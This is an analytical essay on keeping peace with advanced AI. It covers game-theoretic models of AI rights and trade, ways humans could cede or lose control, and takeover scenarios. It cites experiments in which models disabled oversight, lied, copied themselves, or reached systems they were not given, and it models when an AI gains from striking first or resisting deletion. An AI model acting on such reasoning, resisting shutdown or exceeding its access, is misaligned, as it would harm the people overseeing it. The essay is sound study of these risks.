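Under that law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather have a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The system has a reason to resist deletion or retraining. If it does resist, the police and the government will take the company's side. Each side therefore has something to gain by disabling the other first, and Salib and Goldstein give the choices these payoffs:

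| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An "attack" by people can simply mean shutting the system down. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

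The exact numbers are illustrative, but their ranking matters. If a surprise attack brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, peace would be an equilibrium, and each side would attack only if it feared that the other was about to. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Some obvious remedies fail in this model. A treaty not to fight would not help, because no court would remain to punish a side that broke it and won. Threats of punishment would not help either, because the AI already expects people to delete it. A right not to be deleted might work. If people kept the AI working mostly for them but treated it well enough to make obedience worth 1,500, it would obey, and people would still get 3,500. But if an unanswered attack gives people 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would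 not hold, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 to secure obedience, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they get from mutual peace. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the right would last, since everything it gained would be a loss to people.

### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. A court can enforce a deal of that size and both sides gain from it, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity.

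In their model, each deal earns each side 3. After 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. This calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting a later gain for less than the same gain now. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number of deals required, but that is true only if it is very mild. If each deal counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only

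3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000.

The AI gains more from trading than from attacking only if its discount factor from one deal to the next is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, it would have to value a gain a year away at 80% or more of the same gain today, and with one deal a week, at 97% or more. The right to trade therefore protects people only if the AI is patient or trade is very frequent.

The model also gives the winner of a war a single payoff and nothing afterwards, but a victorious AI could presumably carry on working alone. If it gained 1 a round that way, trade would need more than 2,500 rounds to overtake attack, and if it gained 3 a round, trade would never catch up.

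Salib and Goldstein think an AI would earn less alone because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of legal work brings in $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines, since people do not run on chips. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. This is close to MIRI's point about horses, though here the outcome depends on which resource runs short as well as on how capable the AI is.

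Even if lasting trade is worth more than attacking, the new game has two equilibria. In one both sides trade, and in the other both attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9% sure that people will keep the peace before trading is its better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, it only has to be 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to attack, as a costly signal that people mean to cooperate.

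They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it more plausible that trade can reduce violence, but neither side in these conflicts could copy itself or permanently do without the other side's workers.

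Companies might not choose to build AIs with rights. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses whether they could do so at a profit. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi suggests that a company would have to persuade its systems to hand over some of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them. Assadi thinks this would give companies a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. It would also give them a reason to lobby against the rights, because today they keep everything their systems earn.

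### Relying on law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier case for law in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He asks readers to imagine that they have to move to another country. Most would look for a place where they could prosper and theft and violence were rare, and would care much less about how its people answered surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. He argues that what robots want matters little if they get it mainly through trade, under a law that everyone accepts. Once robots became vastly more capable, people would be like retirees, who have little work to offer and depend on the law to protect their savings.

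In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why younger people don't rob all the retirees, though they could. The robbers would have to organise, which is difficult, and each would then fear being in the next group to be robbed. Retirees also have friends and relatives who would warn and defend them. Hanson expects robots to leave people alone for the same reasons, provided that they gain power gradually, live and work among people, and settle disputes with each other under the same law. The advantage of this argument over Salib and Goldstein's is that it could still protect people whose work was worthless.

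The fear of being next would stop robots from robbing people only if such theft made robots less safe from each other. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026), discusses a hard case for this view, the British settlement of Tasmania. The settlers respected each other's property while they took the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, most of whom died within a few decades. The settlers could draw a clear line between themselves and their victims, so the theft did not make their own farms less secure. Hanson says violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wants people and robots to mix. But AI systems might organise much more easily with each other than with people, however closely they all lived together. Salib and Goldstein concede that the incentives they describe could fail if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself.

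*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from much the same concern as MIRI's, that a strong enough AI would gain more by taking people's property than by trading with them. Its author had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, but came to find Hanson's view somewhat more plausible.

Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that an AI that wanted people to get what they want would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. That is surely right, but it doesn't help if developers cannot reliably give an AI such a goal. Hanson's later post *Seek Peace, Not Values* says that robots' values matter and that people have something to fear from robots, but argues that worrying about values distracts people from building institutions that would keep the peace with strangers of any kind.

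### How much the future has to count

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows more exactly when self-interest is enough for peace. In each round, each of the two players can cooperate or defect, which here means cheating or attacking. Each player gets a reward R if both cooperate and a punishment P if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets the temptation payoff T, and T > R > P. The weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one is w, a number between 0 and 1.

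Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. A player who always cooperates gets

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + wP / (1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An AI that gives future payoffs a weight of 0.7 gets 10 by cooperating and about 7.3 by defecting, so it cooperates.

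Now suppose the AI grows stronger. It can take more in a surprise attack, so T rises to 6, and it loses less in open conflict, so P rises to 2.5. The threshold becomes 3/3.5, or about 0.86. The AI with a weight of 0.7 still gets 10 by cooperating but now gets about 11.8 by defecting, so it defects even though neither its goals nor the law has changed. Once P reaches R, punishment no longer leaves the AI worse off than cooperation. The threshold is then 1, and an AI that discounts the future at all will not cooperate.

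Rules can lower the threshold again. If better opportunities for trade raised R from 3 to 4.5, the threshold for the stronger AI would fall to about 0.43, which is lower than it was before the AI grew stronger.

The weight an AI puts on the future also depends on whether it expects to keep operating. An AI that values later rounds as much as the present one, but sees a 20% chance each round that its owner will replace it with a system that has other goals, has a weight of 0.8. That is enough to sustain cooperation if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.86. Cooperation is even harder to sustain if both sides know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both sides defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein's result also requires that trade have no fixed end. Companies that retire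 their models on a published schedule may therefore be weakening one of the incentives that could keep those models peaceful.

### A first strike that ends the game

These thresholds assume that the victim of an attack survives to punish it. A decisive first strike removes the future in which the punishment would come. Suppose that a strike succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, the AI gets T in every round from then on, and if it fails, the AI gets nothing. The strike is worth sT / (1 − w), while cooperating is worth R / (1 − w), so the AI does better by striking if

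s > R / T.

With R = 3 and T = 5, the AI strikes once its chance of success is above 60%. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the AI values the future. A patient AI is no safer than an impatient one, because it would also gain from a successful strike in every later round.

The argument about rules therefore also depends on capability, since the chance of success depends largely on what the AI can do. Salib and Goldstein, who have made a leading proposal for keeping the peace through rights, accept this. Their proposal is for systems of moderate power, which people cannot reliably control but which could not be confident of winning a war without heavy losses. If the first candidates for rights are already strong enough to overpower humanity with almost no losses, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect the moderate range to be wide, because an AI would have to be extraordinarily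 strong before it could ignore both the losses from war and the value of trade. They also admit that an AI might use its wealth to grow out of that range, so they suggest a limit on capability that would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight.

People and AI could both prefer peace to war even if the AI were much stronger. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from war and people could expect 8%, again leaving 20% to bargain over. A peaceful deal would then give people between 8% and 28% of the resources. Rules that prevented a takeover might therefore still leave people with little influence, as in gradual disempowerment.

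People who expected such terms would have a reason to attack while they were still stronger, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to strike early. Salib and Goldstein think growing gains from trade could remove this temptation. People would then have to trust the AI to keep trading once it was strong enough to stop. That would be easier to believe if they kept the AI's chance of a successful strike low, which depends partly on which networks, factories and weapons they let it use.

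## Do people have to give up control for a catastrophe to happen?

If AI systems could use only the networks, factories and weapons that people chose to give them, people could prevent a takeover by refusing access. The danger would then come mainly from human decisions. But if a capable enough system could obtain these things without anyone's consent, refusing access would not help, and people would have to stop before they built it.

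### Three ways to lose control

AI systems could take control, people could give it to them, or people could lose it gradually. A company that lets an AI model handle its payments and contracts could lose control of its business in any of these ways.

The AI could take control without anyone putting it in charge, by hiding what it was doing and locking the managers out of their own accounts. The company would have to run the system with some connection to the outside, and then fail to notice or stop it in time.

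The board would grant control if it voted to let the AI run the business. Someone with the authority has to make that decision, and everyone who could reverse it has to leave it in place.

People can also lose control without any such vote. The managers might let the AI pay small invoices, then large ones, then choose the suppliers, saving money each time. Their mistake would be to dismiss the staff and discard the records they would need to take the work back. Ten years later they could still order a shutdown, but it would bankrupt the company within a week.

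An AI that locks the managers out causes what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an active loss of control. If the managers instead come to rely on the AI too heavily, the loss is passive. An earlier edition of the report, as summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), says that competition and strong trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions. Those decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively.

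The board's vote fits neither category well. If the board could take control back next month, it has not lost control in the report's strict sense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats whether control is "extremely costly" or "impossible" to regain as critical for planning a response. The difference also affects who is responsible. If people could regain control by shutting down every large data centre for a year, leaving the data centres on is partly their choice until regaining control becomes impossible.

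### What each route requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for an active loss of control. A system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access it needs to do harm. An AI that helps run an energy grid or a cloud computing service has opportunities to do harm that a customer service chatbot lacks.

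The condition about deployment refers to something people do, but the words "or can gain" extend it to a system that starts with very little access and obtains the rest by its own skill. The condition therefore doesn't settle the question in favour of the interaction-centred account. The condition about tendencies also involves people, because a system might undermine control on somebody's instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who have grown attached to AI systems and might try to free them for ethical reasons. Someone who did this would be giving away control that everyone else meant to keep.

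Laboratory experiments have produced crude versions of an active loss of control. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of 19 studies of this general kind, which covered eight properties that could help a system seek power, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use, where no study did well.

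Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious flaws. They warn against reading the phrase as a low probability. The only two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness (the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances), although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. All the models studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Better evidence may be hard to get because, as MIRI argues, no safe test can give a system a real chance to seize power.

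Uuk and colleagues leave out the passive route, which has a different kind of evidence. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that AI is already changing many parts of democratic government, largely without the public's notice or consent. This shows that people can delegate a good deal without deciding to, but not that they have lost control. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, for that to happen, people's real influence would have to shrink after AI systems acquire important authority, and then every realistic way of restoring it would have to disappear. At each stage, people could still keep the right to decide or the means to replace the system.

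One guest in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues suggested that people might lose the means of recovery by depending on AI. They would have less reason to learn the skills that keep civilization running, and eventually nobody could teach those skills. This is more plausible for some skills than for others. A country could probably train new accountants from books within a few years, but it might struggle to rebuild a chip industry after its last engineers had retired.

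### The argument that keeping control is enough

Three guests in the same study argued that control, not intelligence, decides whether AI is an existential risk. Koçak and colleagues break the argument into four steps, which in simpler words are:

1. Intelligence and autonomy are separable, so a very intelligent system need not be an uncontrolled one.
2. AI systems are tools. People can limit their autonomy, and generally do keep them under control.
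3. Any existential risk would come from losing control, not from intelligence itself.
4. Since people can keep control, they can avoid the risk.

Useful AI systems need some autonomy just to understand instructions, although intelligence and autonomy are separable in principle, as the proposal for a Scientist AI without goals illustrates. Uuk and colleagues describe an analysis by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under what he calls explicit control, a system does exactly what it is told. If someone tells it to make sure no more spam reaches their inbox, it may close the account. To avoid such mistakes, the system has to work out what the person probably wanted, and the more freedom it has to do this, the less its developers can predict what it will do. People therefore have to give up some control to protect themselves from their own badly worded orders.

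The argument also wrongly equates autonomy with a lack of control. An aircraft's autopilot can fly for hours without instructions, but the pilot can disconnect it at any moment. A bank may be afraid to switch off its old payment software even though the software makes no decisions. Limiting autonomy is therefore one way to keep control, but it isn't always necessary and may not be enough.

The claim that people can limit what AI systems do is reasonable for most of today's systems. For future ones it depends on how quickly the limits improve. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap",

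G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and C_control is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, restrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only a way of organising the question. A growing gap is not necessarily dangerous either. If lorries grow from 10 tonnes to 20, a bridge that can hold 40 is still safe. But the fact that every lorry so far has crossed safely doesn't tell anyone how much the bridge can hold.

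Four other guests on the podcast argued that a far more intelligent system could predict and exploit the people trying to restrain it, and ten argued that self-improving AI would escape human control. The number of speakers on each side doesn't show which side is right, but their disagreement shows that the second step assumes part of what is in dispute. If great intelligence makes a system hard to restrain, people can't take for granted that they will be able to restrain it.

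The claim that the risk would come from losing control and not from intelligence has the same problem. Deep water is dangerous even though people who drown in it die from lack of air. Similarly, if higher intelligence makes a loss of control more likely, it is a cause of the risk even though it acts through that loss.

A catastrophe could also happen while people keep control of powerful AI, if a few companies or states use it to dominate everyone else. A dictator whose AI-run police force obeyed every order would control the system, but the rest of the population might permanently lose its influence over the future. Anyone who argues that people can stay in control therefore needs to specify which people they mean.

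The argument gives good reason to think that an AI catastrophe is not inevitable, but even if these problems could be fixed, it would give little reason to think that one is unlikely. Drivers could avoid nearly every car crash, yet many people still die on the roads. To show that a catastrophe is unlikely, the argument's defenders would need evidence that people will keep control even when they would gain a lot by giving it up.

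### How AI systems could take control without a handover

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people might overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Training a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it for a short time, so a company that had just trained a human-level system would already have the computers to run a great many copies.

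A rough calculation shows how the number depends on the assumptions. If training takes T arithmetic operations, and one copy working at human speed uses r operations a second, the same amount of computation could run

N = T / (r × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 10²⁷ and r is 10¹⁴. Then N is about 320,000, or enough people to fill a medium-sized city. If training took a thousand times as much computation and running a copy cost the same, N would be about 320 million, which is close to the population of the United States. In practice, systems that take more computation to train often cost more to run as well, so N may grow more slowly than T.

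Nobody would have to give these copies authority over society. The company would run them for purposes such as research or customer service. If they shared a goal that conflicted with people's, they could try to earn money, recruit human helpers and gain access to other computers. At first they would depend on the company's electricity and chips, so they would have to avoid attention until they had secured other supplies or nobody could safely switch them off.

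When Karnofsky made this argument, the systems it described did not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably complete some key steps in copying themselves to other computers, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it had been told was its own code to a new server when it had the chance. Identity checks are also no obstacle when a company runs thousands of copies of a model on its own machines.

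In 2019 Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control that might end in a sudden breakdown. In November 2026 he gave a more abrupt account, which the mathematician Olle Häggström summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026). In this scenario, a group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government, without any government or board ever deciding to put the agents in charge.

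Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is the probability that such a system will exist, not that it will attempt a coup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's overall estimate as a 50% chance of disaster if development proceeds as fast as possible.

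Christiano also thinks that people might be unable to control a system even if it had been trained entirely inside a data centre. If training in simulated companies and networks can teach a system how to get things done in the outside world, isolating it during training does not keep it weak. A common picture of a safe laboratory, in which the machine is clever but lacks those skills, would then not apply. The system would still need a way to act on the world, but in Christiano's scenario it has one, because the company already uses its agents for internal work.

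Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* that, in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached outside systems that nobody had given them access to. Supporters of the capability-centred account can point out that the success of a plan to keep AI safe by limiting its access depends on how good the AI is at getting more.

Supporters of the interaction-centred account can reply that OpenAI set the task and relaxed the safeguards. Regaining control was also neither impossible nor extremely costly, so the incident falls well short of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a loss of control. The incident is good evidence that an AI would not need people to grant it access at every step of a takeover, but weak evidence that a whole takeover could succeed.

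### Scenarios in which people hand over control

People give up control in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. An American company uses AI agents to speed up its research and finds signs that its most advanced system is misaligned. In one ending, the company slows down and builds a safer system. In the other, the company and the government fear losing a race with China and keep going. They give the next systems more and more authority, until the AI no longer needs people and kills them.

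The darker ending depends heavily on these decisions. Official support lets the AI build robots and factories openly while it still needs human workers. Without that support, it would have to acquire an industrial base in secret or by force, which would be slower and easier to notice. But the story doesn't require anyone to knowingly give away humanity's future. The leaders agree because they believe the system is working for them, and they don't get what they agreed to.

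Some people would knowingly give up control to an AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), who had recently moved to San Francisco, reports that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who works at a large AI company, did not want humanity to lose control permanently but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and thought losing control was much better than everyone dying. Teslo also heard a few people say they would accept human extinction if something better replaced humanity.

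Teslo thinks the "handover" vision is much closer to a dystopia than its supporters admit. People would be comfortable, but they would no longer decide their civilization's direction, and it is hard to see what democracy would mean or when most of humanity would have consented. Conversations in one city are limited evidence of what AI companies will do, but they suggest that some of the people best placed to prevent a handover may not try very hard.

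The case for handing over control willingly rests on the hope that a superintelligence could run the world better than people can. Teslo discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who appears to favour letting a godlike AI choose its own direction once people have satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. As Teslo asks, how could they find out? Suppose they think a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned system always passes their tests, but a misaligned one also passes 80% of the time, because it recognises the tests and behaves well. If the system passes, the chance that it is aligned is

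0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56,

which is hardly better than before. If a misaligned system passed only 1% of the time, the chance would be about 99%. A willing handover is only as safe as the tests that come before it, and people would be relying on them for a decision they might never be able to reverse.

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, gives a different reason to hand over control. It warns that AI systems could lock in the moral beliefs of people living today, many of which may be mistaken. It therefore argues for handing over to systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even if these differ greatly from current practice. The essay also warns that AI systems built only to maximise profit, with no moral aims, could take control of most of the world's resources.

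These worries show that keeping people in charge has risks too, since people have often been wrong about ethics. But they do not require people to give up control permanently. People could ask such systems for moral advice, follow it when they found it convincing, and keep the power to stop. Progress might be slower, and people might ignore good advice, but they could correct the system if its reasoning turned out to be wrong.

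Supporters and critics of a handover also disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), one of the main disagreements between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil is over how well AI systems would treat people once those systems far exceeded humanity in numbers and intelligence, and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. If the systems treated people well, losing control would not lead to extinction. Permanently losing influence would still be an existential catastrophe, unless a good enough life could make up for that loss.

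### What "ceding control" means

The claim that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people give up control is ambiguous, because giving up control could mean anything from connecting a system to the internet to a parliament voting to put a machine in charge of the army. Whether the claim is true depends on which of these acts count.

| Meaning of "ceding control" | If AI takes control | If people grant control | If people lose control by degrees |
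|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a system that has some connection to the world | Nearly always necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Giving a system authority over important decisions | Not necessary | Necessary | Necessary, usually in small steps |
| Knowingly giving up the power to take authority back | Not necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |

If switching on a connected system counts as giving up control, almost every route to catastrophe involves doing so. There might be rare exceptions, such as a system that did harm during training, before anyone had decided to use it. That people must usually take this step offers little comfort, because switching on a system is not the same as deciding that it will do harm. MIRI could also accept that catastrophe requires giving up control in this sense, because it advises against building superintelligence in the first place.

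If giving up control means knowingly granting authority to an AI, the claim that a catastrophe requires it would be much more reassuring, because people could simply refuse. But nobody grants such authority in Christiano's scenario, and people could also gradually lose influence over the economy and the state without granting it. Defending the claim in this sense would require showing that these routes are impossible or very unlikely, and the fact that somebody always switches the machine on doesn't show that.

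It also matters who gives up control. A few executives could grant an AI system control over their company's computers and weapons contracts, and with them a large share of everyone's future. This would be a handover, since the executives held that power and gave it away willingly, but to the billions of people who had no say, it would look much more like a takeover. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writes that society is approaching a point where key decisions around the world could move from humans to machines. That could happen with the consent of a few hundred people or of several billion, and the machines might end up with the same power either way.

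### When competitors force the choice

Suppose that ten companies can each build a system powerful enough to endanger everyone if they put it in charge of important decisions. Each company has a 90% chance of refusing to do so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Each company would have to be about 99% likely to refuse for there to be a 90% chance that none gives in. So even if every company is very likely to refuse, one may still cede control on behalf of everyone else.

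The decisions are unlikely to be independent, because competition pushes companies to copy whoever gives in first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop, such as limits on a system's access.

A company that stops checking its AI's decisions because its rivals have stopped is like a ship's captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm, an example Aristotle discussed. Nobody would do this in calm weather, but the captain still decides to do it. Aristotle thought such acts were partly voluntary and partly involuntary, but closer to voluntary. The company's directors could refuse and accept the losses, so they bear some responsibility.

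Their decision is a choice, but it isn't easy to prevent. Telling captains to value their cargo more would save very little of it. Unlike captains, who can't calm the sea, companies and governments create the competition between them and could agree to reduce it. They could do so only while they were still able to stop, which is one reason Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. According to Patel, Christiano fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while AI progress was accelerating, and that American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they could see their own models going wrong.

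The employee in Teslo's essay said of superintelligence that "we cannot stop at this point". This is probably true if "we" means one engineer, and perhaps if it means one company. If it means all the companies and governments involved, it is a prediction that they will fail to agree to stop, and the more of them believe it, the less likely they are to try.

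## How much power does greater intelligence bring? The evidence so far

The protection people get from limiting an AI system's access depends partly on how much power intelligence brings by itself. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) makes two predictions about particular skills that researchers can test now.

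The first was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". This applied particularly to teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The second was the same claim about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Both skills could bring power, because someone who sees a crisis coming can prepare for it, and someone persuasive enough can talk a guard into opening a locked door.

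Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many fields a lot of error is unavoidable, because events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, answers that people cannot tell from their own performance how predictable the world is. Its example is predicting protein structures, where accuracy was stuck at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is good evidence that a plateau need not be a limit. But a protein's shape follows from physics, and AlphaFold could learn from a large archive of known structures. Election forecasters don't have thousands of past elections that closely resemble the next one.

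The condition about tools could also make the first prediction impossible to refute. A person who copies an AI's forecast will always tie with it, so if "simple automated tools" included the best AI forecasters, no AI could beat a person who used them. The prediction is only informative if the tools are much weaker, such as a spreadsheet or a search engine.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup by 20 August. De Neufville works with the company whose system came third in spring, but had written a year earlier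 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In September an AI won the cup for the first time and another AI came second, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and the cup ranks individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. A second Metaculus comparison is closer to what they had in mind. It sets the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters against the combined forecast of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

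100 × ln(b / p),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores in the table's second column. The third column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to the right answer if the professionals had given it 50%.

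| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the professionals were well ahead and their lead was growing. A year later it had almost disappeared. The summer gap of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although the results would also fit a true gap of about six points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

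ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that the test's index gives 50 to someone who calls every question an even bet and 100 to someone who is always certain and always right. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, score 68.9. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special preparation score a little over 61.

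The superforecasters, however, answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and says that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes the institute's projection that language models would catch up in mid-2027, but specialised systems had apparently done so by July 2026.

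Read literally, the first prediction has held so far. A tie is not a meaningful win, and one victory in a fifty-question cup is weak evidence of a meaningful advantage. Many of the questions in these contests are also not geopolitical, but about sport, science or the number of cars Tesla will deliver. Still, the prediction looks much more likely to fail than it did in April 2025, and the tie doesn't confirm the theory behind it. AI should stop improving at about the level of trained people if they are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, and pass them if they are not. Both theories predict a period of nearly equal scores, and the change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is right. Another year of scores would be much better evidence.

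### Forecasting the effects of an action

A system that wanted power would need to do more than predict events. It would have to compare what would happen if it did one thing with what would happen if it did another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates three kinds of question that are easy to confuse:

- An ordinary forecast asks whether the Democrats will win the next election.
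- A conditional forecast asks how likely a stock market crash is if they win.
- A causal forecast asks whether their winning would make a crash more likely.

The last two can have very different answers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy will be weak by election day. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. A crash follows a weak economy 30% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time, whoever wins. The Democrats then win 60% of the time, and in two thirds of those cases the economy is weak. The chance of a crash given a Democratic win is

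(2/3) × 0.30 + (1/3) × 0.05 ≈ 0.22.

If the Republicans win, the economy is weak in only a quarter of cases, and the chance of a crash is about 11%. In an accurate conditional forecast, a crash is therefore twice as likely after a Democratic win. But the election result has no effect on whether there is a crash, so influencing elections would not prevent crashes.

When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expect gradual improvement. Causal questions are harder to score because nobody can run the same election twice. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see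 what happens. Researchers can use the game to test whether AI confuses the different kinds of question, though a system that does well in the game might still fail with real voters.

The questions in Metaculus's seasonal comparisons are mostly about the next few months, so the contests also don't test foresight over many years, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least. Even short-term forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have been poor. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. AI has since solved one of these problems.

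### Persuasion

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), measured changes of opinion. In three experiments covering 707 political issues in all, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, then talked with a model that argued for it. The researchers compared their views afterwards with those of people who had not had such a conversation.

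Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 percentage points to a model's effect on opinion. Further training aimed at persuasion increased that effect by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. For example, if a model moves opinion by 8 points, the best extra training would raise that to about 12, the best instructions to about 10, and ten times as much computation to about 9.6. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

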